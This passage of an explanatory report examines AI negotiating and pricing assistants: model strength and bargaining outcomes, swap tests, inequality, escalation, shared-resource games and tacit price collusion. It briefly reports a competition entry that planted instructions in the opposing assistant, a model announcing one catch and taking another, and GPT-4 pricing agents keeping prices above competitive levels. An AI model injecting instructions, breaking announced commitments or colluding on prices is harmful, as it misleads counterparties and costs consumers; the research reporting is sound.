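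All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and better models no longer make some of these errors. In Liang and Xu's supply-contract negotiations a year later, only the weaker models still accepted deals that lost money for one party. A spending cap in the payment system would also stop an assistant from exceeding its user's budget, but it would not stop the assistant from paying $900 for something worth $700 if the cap were $1,000.

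### Two trials with real goods

Anthropic tested the same question in an office market with real people's belongings. In two of the four parallel runs, every participant had Opus. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Haiku instead. Because assignment was random, differences between participants with Opus and those with Haiku should come from the models.

Participants with Opus completed about two more deals each than those with the weaker model. Opus sellers also got an average of $3.64 more for the same item, as Clubic reports, but that figure covers only the 44 items that sold in both mixed runs with a different model acting for the seller each time. An analysis of all 782 deals across the four runs, which also accounts for the buyer's model, puts the advantage of Opus at $2.68 for a seller and $2.45 for a buyer. The average price was about $20 and the median $12,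 so a seller with the weaker model lost roughly 13% of the average price, or 22% of the median.

Anthropic points out a weakness in this estimate. The models were randomly assigned but the deals were not, so if Opus was better at finding promising buyers and sellers, some of its apparent skill at haggling may be skill at searching. The user gains the same amount either way, but haggling takes the money from the other side, whereas a better search may not.

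Participants rated each deal's fairness on Anthropic's scale, where 1 means unfair to one party, 4 means fair to both and 7 means unfair to the other. The averages were 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku, both close to the ideal score of 4. Clubic presents these as marks out of 7, which makes them sound mediocre.

The averages may also hide unfair deals. If the two ends of the scale stand for the seller and the buyer, a Haiku seller who got too little and a Haiku buyer who paid too much would pull the average in opposite directions and cancel out. Separate averages for Haiku sellers and Haiku buyers would show whether this happened.

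Anthropic has a second reason for saying that people didn't notice their disadvantage. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, and ranked the two results without knowing which model was behind each. Seventeen preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result, which could easily be chance. But with only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer the same model for the difference to be statistically significant, so the result is compatible with either no preference or a moderate preference for Opus. The rankings do show that the disadvantage was not obvious, since 11 of the 28 preferred the weaker model's result.

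In the follow-up trial, which Anthropic published in September 2026, employees each brought a book to swap and chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read. Their assistants then bargained on an open trading floor. According to Clubic, 201 employees took part. Half the assistants were told to be "ruthless", and the other half were also told to make sure everyone went home with a book. The cooperative assistants accepted a book that ranked lower for their own user twice as often as the ruthless ones did.

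Anthropic reran the trading floors dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model mattered more than the instructions. Clubic reports that an assistant gained 0.02 points from being ruthless and 0.12 from running on Opus instead of Haiku. The points are based on a ranking of the books that Claude made for each person. When participants ranked ten books themselves, their order agreed with Claude's on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If an assistant trades one book for another that Claude ranks higher, the user would therefore consider the new book worse about four times out of ten. The stronger model's advantage in getting books that people want to read is probably much smaller than 0.12 suggests. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because the assistants knew too little about their users, rather than because they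 traded badly.

### Does it matter what users tell their assistants?

Anthropic's two trials suggest that the bargaining style a user asks for has little effect on the outcome. In the office market, one participant asked for a nice assistant that would not haggle, because the buyers would be colleagues. Another wanted his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Claude identified from the interviews which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining. These participants' goods were not significantly more likely to sell, and as buyers they did not pay significantly less.

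Their goods sold for about $6 more, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they gave in their interviews, which were about $26 higher on average. The goods may have been worth more. If not, the sale price depended on the price a user named and not on the tone they asked for.

Vaccaro and colleagues found large differences between instructions, even though every assistant ran on the same model. Imas, Lee and Misra also held the model fixed in a 2025 study. According to Liang and Xu, differences between the people who wrote the instructions carried over into that study's results and grew. Anthropic notes that this result is somewhat in tension with its own finding.

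The studies' results are compatible, because detailed, tested instructions probably help and a single adjective probably doesn't. Entrants in the competition refined their instructions over several days against test opponents, and many knew a lot about negotiation or AI. Participants in Anthropic's study answered an interviewer's questions for a few minutes, and an instruction like "be aggressive" gives an assistant little guidance. Vaccaro and colleagues also chose GPT-4o-mini partly because it followed instructions faithfully in their pilot tests.

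Liang and Xu found one instruction with a very large effect, which was how patient the assistant should be. Bargaining theory predicts this. In Rubinstein's model of 1982, two parties take turns to make offers, and each round of delay multiplies the value of a deal to a party by a factor δ between 0 and 1. A more patient party has a higher δ. If the party that makes the first offer has δ₁ and the other has δ₂, then

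first party's share of the surplus = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

If both factors are 0.9, the first party gets 0.1/0.19, or about 53%. If the other party's factor drops to 0.8, the first party gets 0.2/0.28, or about 71%, because the other party now loses more by waiting.

In Liang and Xu's experiments, the patience stated in the prompts explained 90% of the variation that the design produced in how the assistants divided the surplus. A firm can state any level of patience, whatever delay actually costs it, so Liang and Xu call stated patience a strategic choice whose best setting depends on the model and on whether it buys or sells.

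Consumers probably couldn't use it to the same effect, though. In the experiment, both assistants were told as fact how patient each party was. In a real encounter, an assistant can only claim to be in no hurry, and the other side doesn't have to believe it.

Bargaining results also depend on which company made the model. When two copies of the same model bargained, the buyer's average share of the surplus was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one did better as a buyer. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, GPT-5.2 took 37.9% and the weaker GPT-5-mini took 35.2%. This pattern did not hold across companies. The strongest Qwen model was the worst seller against other companies' top models, keeping only 27% of the surplus, while Google's kept 48%.

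Anthropic tested only its own models, so its finding that the stronger model negotiates better may not hold in a market with models from several companies. A shopper who chose the model with the best scores on general tests could get a poor negotiator, and the product page would not show this.

### Measuring exploitation by swapping the assistants

The basic measure is the share of the surplus that each user gets. If *s* is the seller's walk-away price, *b* the buyer's and *p* the agreed price, then

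seller's share = (*p* − *s*) / (*b* − *s*)

and the buyer gets the rest. As the $92 bicycle showed, one lopsided share doesn't prove that the assistants caused it. The swap test runs the negotiation again with the two models exchanged and the users, goods, instructions and walk-away prices unchanged.

Suppose a seller would accept $40 for a used camera and the buyer would pay up to $100, so the surplus is $60. Model A is the stronger assistant.

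| | Price | Seller's share | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sells, B buys | $82 | 70% | 30% |
| B sells, A buys | $64 | 40% | 60% |

Half the difference between the two seller's shares is the advantage of model A:

(70% − 40%) / 2 = 15 percentage points, or $9 per camera

The seller's share averages 55% across the two sales, so selling this camera gave an advantage of 5 points over an even split, whichever model the seller had. If the camera had sold for $82 both times, the difference between the models would not have explained the lopsided price. This calculation assumes that A's advantage is equally large whether it buys or sells. Zhu and colleagues' results show that this can be quite wrong, so a careful test also pairs each model with a copy of itself.

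Language models give varying answers, so one swap is not enough. Vaccaro and colleagues found that 100 to 200 negotiations per entry were usually enough for the same entry to keep winning when they resampled the results. Failed negotiations also have to count, with a share of zero for both sides. An assistant that takes 65% of the surplus in each deal but closes only 60 deals in 100 gets 39% of the available surplus, while one that takes 50% and closes 90 gets 45%. Counting only closed deals would make the first look like the better negotiator.

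Liang and Xu ran a test of this kind, in which top models from two companies bargained and then switched sides. The switch moved the division of the surplus by 7 to 18 percentage points. Under the assumption used in the camera example, one model's advantage over the other was 3.5 to 9 points.

Anthropic's office market came close to a swap test, because many of the same goods sold under different models. But Anthropic reported prices instead of shares of the surplus, and an extra $2.68 is 27% of a $10 surplus but about 5% of a $50 one. To calculate shares, Anthropic would have needed to know the most each buyer would pay for each item, which people rarely know before they see the item.

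A swap test measures the effect of whatever the researcher swaps, so to find out whether the instructions make a difference, the researcher has to swap them and keep the models in place. The test also doesn't show how an assistant obtained a high share. The competition entry that planted instructions would look like a skilled negotiator, so someone also has to read the transcripts.

### Do assistants widen the gap between people or narrow it?

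According to Clubic, Michelle Vaccaro, who ran the competition, told the Financial Times that personal agents are an opportunity for people who never had the time or money for a negotiator. But she warned that if well-off people get the best agents first, this could reinforce existing advantages and widen inequality in bargaining power. Prothom Alo, a Bengali newspaper, raises a similar concern about small businesses, which may have to bargain with large firms that use the strongest models.

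Companies already charge for some use of AI assistants. Clubic reports that OpenAI offers its personal agents, which are called dots and run on GPT-6 Astra, only to subscribers of two of the more expensive ChatGPT plans, so people on cheaper plans don't get one. Meta lets people use Muse for free up to a limit and charges for more. Because paying Meta mostly buys more use, someone who negotiates twice a year may lose nothing by not paying.

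In the office market, people with the weaker model got worse prices and many didn't notice, which supports the pessimists on this point. Shoppers who think every deal was fair will keep a bad assistant that they could otherwise replace. Zhu and colleagues add that consumers may run small models on their own phones while large merchants run large ones on cloud servers, so that small losses add up over many purchases.

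A better model costs about the same whatever it negotiates, but its benefit grows with the size of the deal. By Anthropic's estimates, the benefit is around $2.50 on a $20 item, so someone would need to make eight such deals a month to recover an extra $20 subscription. On a $30,000 car, the 2% disadvantage that Zhu and colleagues measured for buyers with weaker models is $600. This favours firms and people who make large deals or many deals, but someone with an ordinary income could also pay for one month of a better assistant, buy the car and cancel.

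Anthropic estimates that the price rises by $2.68 if only the seller upgrades from Haiku to Opus and falls by $2.45 if only the buyer does. If both upgrade, these effects nearly cancel, and the price is 23 cents higher than when both had Haiku. Each side therefore has a reason to pay for the stronger model, but when both do, the company that sells it benefits most, considering price alone. Opus also closed more deals, which benefited both sides.

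Some errors disappear as models improve, which is a reason for optimism. Someone whose assistant never exceeds their budget or sells at a loss is better off than Zhu and colleagues' simulated users were, even if a richer person has a better assistant. The capabilities of expensive models also tend to become available cheaply within a year or so. This protects people from the worst deals, but the gap remains if merchants upgrade at the same pace. The most capable model was not always the best bargainer in Liang and Xu's results, so paying more may not reliably buy an advantage until someone publishes bargaining scores.

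Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect demand for agents to depend on how users weigh the quality of a decision against the effort an agent saves them. A person who lets a mediocre assistant sell a lamp for $2 too little, and spends no time on the sale, may have made a sensible choice. They have been exploited in the narrow sense that the other assistant took some of the surplus, but they are still better off if the lamp would otherwise have stayed in the attic.

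The case for narrowing compares a person who has a cheap assistant with the same person negotiating alone against a professional, while the case for widening compares people who have different assistants. Both could be true. Suppose a tenant negotiating with a professional letting agent gets 20% of the surplus alone, 40% with a free assistant and 50% with an expensive one. Assistants would then help every tenant but also create a 10-point difference between tenants that didn't exist before.

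There is fairly good evidence on how stronger assistants compare with weaker ones, at least between models from one company, but little evidence on how having an assistant compares with having none. Liang and Xu cite work by Kirshner and colleagues (2026), who found language models more inclined than people to reach agreement, which raises the total gain but possibly also inequality. Vaccaro and colleagues had 259 people bargain against their entrants' assistants in 1,550 negotiations, but in the 2025 paper they were still collecting data and used the results mainly to check that people and assistants rate negotiations alike. Neither of Anthropic's trials had a group of employees who haggled for themselves. Adding such a group to the swap test as a third condition, with the same goods and walk-away prices, would show how much an ordinary person gains from having any assistant.

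## Escalation between assistants

Escalation is a sequence in which each assistant's reply makes the other's next move more costly or more aggressive. Both users can lose from it, whereas when a stronger assistant exploits a weaker one, the money one user loses goes to the other. Assistants can escalate by racing to commit to a position, by retaliating, or by following rules that are harmless alone but keep triggering each other.

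### Racing to commit

Take again the bicycle whose seller would accept $60 and whose buyer would pay $100, and suppose that two flexible assistants would split the surplus evenly, $20 each. Before they talk, either assistant can bind itself: the seller's to take no less than $90, the buyer's to pay no more than $70. If only one does this, the other does best to accept, because a gain of $10 is better than no sale. If both do it, there is no sale. The seller's gain comes first in each cell:

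| | Buyer's assistant stays flexible | Buyer's assistant binds itself to $70 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's assistant stays flexible | 20, 20 | 10, 30 |
| Seller's assistant binds itself to $90 | 30, 10 | 0, 0 |

Two assistants that can each commit to a price are playing a game of chicken. An assistant that can see the other's commitment should give way, so providers race to commit first. That race could end with both assistants committing before either has seen the other's commitment.

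Suppose they choose at the same moment, and let *q* be the probability that the other assistant binds itself. Binding and staying flexible are equally good if

30(1 − *q*) = 20(1 − *q*) + 10*q*, so *q* = 1/2

In this equilibrium, there is a 25% chance that both assistants bind themselves and the sale falls through. Each user gains $15 on average, $5 less than with two flexible assistants. Greedier commitments make the outcome much worse. If the seller's assistant holds out for $99 and the buyer's for $61, an assistant that gives way gains its user only $1, so *q* rises to 95% and about 90% of sales fall through.

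All of this assumes that the other side believes the commitment. Any assistant can write "this is my final offer", and current models often don't do what they announce. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) describes a fishing game in which agents publicly announce their catch before choosing it. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced 0 fish and took 5, explaining that its announcement would encourage the others to behave in a way that made its own catch safe. In another, it announced 2 and took none, because it didn't trust the others' figures and feared that the lake would collapse. It broke the second announcement out of caution, so a count of broken announcements overstates hostility.

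A commitment is more convincing when an assistant can't undo it. Some wallets issue single-use payment cards with a spending limit to protect shoppers from overspending. A $70 limit also makes a buyer's assistant more convincing when it refuses to pay more than $70. The seller's assistant can't check whether there is a second card, which probably limits this effect for now.

### Retaliation

Suppose a client's assistant withholds $50 from a designer's invoice because a delivery was late, and the designer's assistant holds back some files in return. Each assistant has been told only to match the harm to its user, but each overestimates that harm by a fifth. Holding back the files therefore costs the client $60, and the next replies cost $72 and $86. The sixth move costs $124, and by then the dispute has cost the two users almost $500 in total.

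Whether a dispute like this grows depends on both assistants' reply rules. If one side answers with *a* times the harm it received and the other with *b* times, each full round multiplies the harm by *a* × *b*. Here that is 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. If one assistant replied at 0.8 instead, the product would be 0.96 and the dispute would slowly die out. One assistant can therefore stop the escalation, but it has to reply with less harm than it received. If it only matched the other side, the product would be 1 × 1.2 and the harm would still grow.

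Language models retaliate in repeated games. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models play repeated dilemmas in which each player could cooperate or defect. The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a player that had defected in the previous round. The paper cites earlier work that found older models more forgiving than people, although GPT-4 was already unforgiving in the games that Akata and colleagues ran. Because these games offer so few moves, they show that models respond in kind but can't show whether they would respond more harshly.

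Models can make harsher moves in military simulations. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of eight fictional states. According to the summary by Hammond and colleagues, all five models escalated in some form, and arms races developed even from a neutral start. These results transfer poorly to consumer assistants. A shopper's assistant can walk away from a shop, an option that states don't have with their neighbours. A shop and its customer also share courts, card companies that reverse payments and, usually, a wish to do business. The models tested are more than two years old, too. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that assistants become aggressive only when provoked.

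### The $23 million textbook

Escalation does not require a threat or a grievance. In spring 2011, a researcher in the laboratory of Michael Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, searched Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, while two sellers offered new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91.

Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, worked out the cause by reloading the page for more than a week. One seller, profnath, set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

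0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

which is a rise of about 27%. Starting from the prices at the first sighting, the two factors give:

| Rounds since first sighting | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.73 million | $2.20 million |
| 1 | $2.19 million | $2.79 million |
| 2 | $2.78 million | $3.54 million |
| 10 | $18.65 million | $23.70 million |

Both rules would have been reasonable against a human seller. If a rival had kept its price at $50, profnath would have charged $49.92 and bordeebook $63.53. Undercutting slightly is an ordinary way to win a sale. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone ordered, which would explain the markup. As with retaliation, the prices escalated because the product of the two factors was greater than 1. If profnath had undercut by 22% instead of 0.17%, the prices would have gradually fallen.

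The price peaked on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, exactly 1.27059 times as much. From there, the same two rules would take 51 rounds to push the price past $23.7 million again, or about seven weeks at one round a day. Two assistants that completed a round every ten seconds would get there in under nine minutes.

It seems that nobody paid these prices. The loss was a missed sale, since nobody could buy a new copy at an ordinary price. The sellers gained nothing either, unlike sellers whose algorithms keep prices high together. The two programs were much simpler than today's assistants. A language model would probably detect that a textbook shouldn't cost a million dollars, but it might well accept a price that had risen gradually from $60 to $90.

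### Tables, tariffs and retention lines

Assistants can also escalate without communicating, by competing for a shared resource. Suppose 100 parties want to eat out on Saturday in a town with 150 tables. If each party books one table, everybody eats. Now suppose 30 parties have assistants that each book four tables so that their users can decide later. They take 120 tables, which leaves 30 for the other 70 parties. Forty parties find nothing, although the assistants will eventually cancel 90 bookings. Those 40 parties have reason to use such an assistant the following week and to have it book earlier. Once everyone does this, the first 37 parties to book hold 148 of the 150 tables.

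Mass switching works in a similar way. Hammond and colleagues worry that assistants could move savings between banks so readily that they cause a bank run. This is more likely if assistants tend to make the same choice, and there is some evidence that they do. Andreessen Horowitz's *Welcome to the B2A Economy* reports 11,307 test runs with four consumer agents. When one agent picked a product, there was a 73% chance that at least one other picked it too, and in nearly a quarter of cases all four had the same top pick. Andreessen Horowitz is an investment firm, and it ran the test with a company that sells to businesses that may want agents to choose their products, so both have an interest in the result. Agents that agree on products such as headphones also may not agree on banks.

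When customers' agents face companies' agents, each side's improvement gives the other a reason to spend more. Suppose an internet provider has 100 customers on a $60 monthly plan, and ten of them phone and get a $15 discount, so it earns $5,850 a month. Then all 100 get assistants that phone on their behalf. To earn the same amount, the provider raises the list price to $73.50, and everyone pays $58.50 after the discount. Ninety customers save $1.50 each, and the ten who used to haggle pay $13.50 more. A customer who had no assistant and didn't call would pay $73.50. The provider also has to handle ten times as many calls, so it will either raise the price further to cover them or use an agent of its own. Competition from other providers would soften these effects, as would customers leaving.

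Companies are already responding. The Business Times reports that US retailers use AI to estimate which consumers will stay at a given price. Inside Retail's *Who makes the cut when Meta’s Muse AI goes shopping?* describes an executive whose assistant booked her a hair appointment and declined a $76.50 add-on without asking her. A salon that loses enough of these sales will look for offers that assistants won't decline.

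Amazon's dispute with Meta has gone further. Amazon blocked Muse in September 2026, and one of its concerns was that shoppers could buy without seeing an advertisement. Mint's opinion piece *Fierce AI rivalry to become everyone’s agent-in-chief could reshape e-commerce beyond recognition* predicts that shopping sites will "arm up with agents of their own" and warns that a maze of barriers could close much of the internet to assistants. That would hurt both shoppers and shops. However, Inside Retail reports that Amazon and Meta have since held talks, and that Amazon's chief executive asked for a "fair exchange of value". Companies that expect to deal with each other for years have a strong reason to stop escalating before both lose.

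### Do newer models share better?

Researchers usually study overuse with fishing games. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best known of these, GovSim, to test whether language models can manage a shared resource. Five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see everyone's catch and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100 tons. The group can therefore catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons per agent. If each agent takes 12, the lake falls to 80 tons after the first month and 40 after the second, and the agents empty it in the third. They catch 160 tons in total, compared with 600 over a year at 10 each.

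Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake and on two equivalent problems, a pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for all 12 months in 8 of 15 runs, and Claude 3 Opus did so in 7. Most of the models never kept it going for the full year, and several ruined it in the first month. When a greedy newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents that had already been cooperating, the resource survived in 5 of 15 runs instead of 8. A difference of three runs could be chance, but the average gain also fell by almost half, from 66.0 to 34.8.

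Newer models probably do better when there is plenty to share. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, gave eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, a similar lake. Each agent needed seven units a round, so five agents needed 35 of the 50 units the lake could supply. The community lasted all 12 rounds in 72.5% of 40 runs, but it did so without any agent starving in only 52.5%. These results aren't directly comparable with GovSim's, because the need for seven units gave the agents a target well below the limit. When Rehm shrank the lake until it could no longer feed five agents, only 20% of the runs lasted.

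Rehm also let the agents write laws as short programs and vote on them. With an ample lake, survival without starvation rose to 75%, although the gain may be due to chance, given the number of comparisons. In the shrinking lake, the laws barely helped. Extended reasoning raised survival without starvation there from 2.5% to 27.5%, but all of those successes involved removing some agents from the group. If the agents were people's assistants, the group would have saved the lake by shutting some users out of it. A reserve of 100 units in a common treasury also raised survival without starvation to 27.5%, and ten of the eleven communities that succeeded this way kept all five members.

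Scarcity also determined the outcome in *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), in which four copies of a model acted as households sharing an energy reserve. Each household had instructions to keep its own power on and couldn't communicate with the others. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve when it could replenish as much as they needed, and drained it when they needed at least 10% more than that. The households could have avoided this by cutting flexible use and storing more of their own surplus.

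Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even perfectly selfish planners would have kept the reserve going if they valued each round at 95% of the one before. The models behaved more like planners who cared much less about the future, so selfishness alone doesn't explain the failure. An assistant instructed to serve its user would have served that user better by taking less.

Early evidence suggested that models which reason before they answer cooperate less. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave each of seven agents 20 tokens per round, multiplied whatever they put into a common pool by 1.6 and shared it equally. Agents could also join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. The reasoning model o1-mini free-rode, defined as giving five tokens or fewer, 69% of the time and o1-preview 51%, while four ordinary models never did.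 The rate for o3-mini, another reasoning model, ranged from 0% to 30% depending on how much it reasoned, and was lowest at the middle setting. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) likewise found that groups with more reasoning models cooperated less and earned less in repeated games.

By 2026 the difference between reasoning and ordinary models had mostly disappeared, because ordinary models had stopped cooperating too. In Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot dilemmas, Gemini 3 Flash defected with and without reasoning, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The older GPT-4o was the exception, cooperating about half the time. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all models on text produced by reasoning models.

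Their models were also instructed to maximise their own points, an instruction Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had deliberately left out. In a one-shot dilemma with that instruction, defecting is the correct answer. The instruction is fairly realistic, since it is close to what a user wants from a bargaining assistant. But the result reflects the task more than the models' character, and reasoning helped in Rehm's shrinking lake, where the agents needed to look ahead.

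### Could assistants calm disputes instead?

An assistant can avoid taking offence, draft many compromises without getting tired, and leave an insult out of the summary it gives its user. Hughes and colleagues suggest that assistants could act as mediators and search a much larger range of possible agreements than people can face to face. Some results support this. Liang and Xu's models reached a deal in almost 99% of their negotiations. In GovSim, letting the agents talk cut overuse by 21%, and in one run four established agents persuaded a greedy newcomer to fish less.

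Tewolde and colleagues provide the best evidence, because they compared several ways of making cooperation pay. The scale runs from 0%, where everyone defects, to 100%, where everyone cooperates:

| Arrangement | Share of the cooperative gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partners each round, with their past behaviour visible | 23–32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that acts for those who delegate to it | 70% |
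| Contracts that pay players for cooperating | 80% |

Models that defected without an arrangement mostly cooperated when there was a contract, and most gave self-interest as a reason. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users moving to whichever model earned more, cooperation rose to between 90% and 100% under repetition, mediation and contracts. This result is encouraging because it doesn't rely on every provider building a kind assistant.

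But the experiment enforced the contracts automatically, and every player could trust the mediator. Two strangers' assistants on a resale site have neither advantage, so their situation is most like the arrangement with new partners, which helped least, or like no arrangement at all. The contracts also didn't share the gains evenly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was sometimes too generous, earned 56% on this scale, while Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114%. A user whose assistant avoids conflict may therefore end up with less.

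None of these experiments involved a real quarrel between two people. Assistants seem likely to calm disputes where a platform enforces agreements and both users expect to return, but it is much less certain that they will do so anywhere else.

### Early signs and circuit breakers

Escalation is easiest to stop early, when every move still looks ordinary. Five measurements can reveal it, and all of them can raise false alarms:

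| Sign | What to measure | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Replies keep growing | Change over a full round, counting both sides' moves | Costs really have risen |
| Use exceeds renewal | Requests per round compared with what returns | A short seasonal peak |
| Assistants hold more than they use | Open bookings per user, and the share they cancel | A group organiser |
| Options disappear | Final offers, expiry times, withdrawn alternatives | A genuine deadline |
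| Many assistants move together | Share of switches that go to one supplier within an hour | A better offer |

Monitoring requests usually gives an earlier warning than monitoring the resource. In the scarcest version of the energy experiment, the reserve took five to seven rounds to fall below the level at which it refilled fastest. Requests were measurably excessive before that, but the reserve was still full enough to cover them.

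A circuit breaker can halt an activity when a measurement crosses a set threshold. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US shares began to fall rapidly at 2.32 pm and had lost a trillion dollars in value by 2.47 pm. Hughes and colleagues report that many experts blame automated trading programs, whose sales triggered further sales. The cycle ended only when a circuit breaker paused the market, and most of the value returned within about twenty minutes.

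The pause works because each program stops receiving the signal it was reacting to, and people get time to look at what is happening. But it doesn't fix the rules the programs follow. If both booksellers had paused for a day and then restarted the same programs, the price of the fly book would have kept climbing by 27% a round.

The threshold matters as much as the pause. A limit of 30% a day would never have stopped the booksellers, because no single round raised the price by more than 27%. A rule that halted any price once it had doubled would have stopped them after three rounds, at about $275 if the climb had begun at $134.97. The second rule would also block some honest price rises, such as when a book suddenly becomes collectable, so it should have a person check the price instead of forbidding it.

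Stock markets have an operator that can pause all trading. A resale site or booking platform can do the same for the assistants that use it. Two assistants that deal by email have no operator, so each needs its own limit, such as a maximum number of rounds or a maximum total cost, after which it stops and asks its user. The limit weakens the user's bargaining position if the other assistant discovers it. A seller who knows the buyer's assistant will stop after ten rounds can refuse to concede until the ninth, so an assistant should keep its limit private or vary it.

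## Price collusion between assistants

The two booksellers earned nothing from their runaway prices. Pricing agents can also keep prices moderately above the competitive level, so that both sellers earn more at their customers' expense, as the two lamp shops did through tacit collusion.

### Why a high price can last without an agreement

Two shops sell the same headphones, and each uses an agent to set its price. When both charge a high price, each earns $10 a day. If one undercuts the other, it earns $15 that day. If both charge a low price, each earns $6 a day. An agent that considers only today would undercut. But the other shop's agent will see the new price and lower its own, so the undercutter earns $5 more on the first day and $4 less on every later day.

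Let δ be the value a shop puts today on a dollar that it will earn tomorrow. Keeping the high price is worth 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + …, which adds up to 10/(1 − δ). Undercutting once and competing from then on is worth 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ). The high price therefore lasts if

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ), so δ ≥ (15 − 10)/(15 − 6) = 5/9

The general form of this condition comes from *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026). Both sellers have to meet it, so one impatient seller is enough to break the arrangement. A higher target price requires more patience, because undercutting it is more profitable.

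Real shops easily pass this test. At 5% interest a year, a dollar earned tomorrow is worth more than 99.9 cents today, and agents that change prices every hour shorten the wait further. Two other requirements are harder to meet.

The punishment has to last long enough to deter undercutting. If the second shop competes for a single day and then returns to the high price, undercutting gains $5 and costs at most $4, so even a shop that values future profit as much as today's would undercut. With two days of punishment, the cost is 4δ + 4δ², which reaches $5 when δ is about 0.72.

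The second shop also has to notice the price cut. If it does so with probability ρ, Keppo and colleagues' condition becomes

δ ≥ 5/(5 + 4ρ)

The threshold is 5/9, or 56%, when the shop notices every cut. It rises to 71% if the shop notices half of them and to 83% if it notices a quarter.

Competing every day for $6 remains an equilibrium even when all these requirements hold. As Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, we can use the theory to work out which prices can last, but not to predict which of them two particular programs will reach. We need experiments and market data to predict that.

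### Learning programs and German petrol stations

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known early experiment. Its pricing programs used Q-learning, which means they tried out prices, estimated what each one would earn in the long run and shifted towards the best. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When one cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

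*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) gives two reasons to doubt that shops would use such programs. The programs need long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit them.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. No public record showed which stations had bought the software, so the study inferred this from sudden changes in a station's behaviour, such as how often it changed prices and how fast it responded to rivals. It found that margins rose only at stations with local competitors and, in markets with two or three stations, only if every station adopted the software.

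The percentages quoted for this study measure different things. The 28% in the 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues is the rise in margins in two-station markets where both stations adopted algorithmic pricing. The abstract of the published article gives no percentage. Two of the study's authors, Clark and Ershov, summarise the later results in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), which has the same short title as the study. They report that adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average, and by almost 40% in markets of two or three stations that all adopted, compared with similar markets where none did. These are increases in the margin, so for a station that keeps 8 cents on a litre, 40% is about 3 cents.

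Stations in markets where every station had adopted the software were more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. That resembles punishment for undercutting, though a station that just matches low prices would behave the same way. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies. The study probably shows that the software weakened competition, but it is less conclusive about how.

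### Pricing agents built on language models

Language models remove the training problem. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents, each working for one firm, set prices for 300 periods. On a scale where each product costs $1 to supply, competition between the firms would lead to a price of about $1.47, and a monopolist that owned both would charge about $1.92. The agents knew the cost but not how demand worked. Each saw both firms' prices for the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. Each agent's main instruction was to maximise its user's long-run profit. The agents could not message each other.

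The researchers tested two versions of the instructions in 21 runs each. One repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level. With the version that mentioned pricing below the competitor, prices averaged $1.69 over the last 50 periods. The version that stressed profitability usually led to higher prices, sometimes above $1.92, and to profits close to a monopolist's.

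The agents' predictions of a price war are part of the explanation. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the runs to an earlier point and replaced the agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the next price by about 4 cents on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by about as much.

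The punishment looks weak. With the more collusive instructions, when one agent lowered its price by 10 cents, the other's next price was only about 1 cent lower. If an agent had cut its price from $1.92 to $1.66 and kept it there, these estimates imply that its rival would eventually have lowered its own by about 5 cents, and the first agent would have earned about 39 per period instead of 34. The agents may therefore have kept prices high for fear of a price war that their rival would not have started. But the estimates come from ordinary price changes, and a sudden large cut might have provoked a harsher reply.

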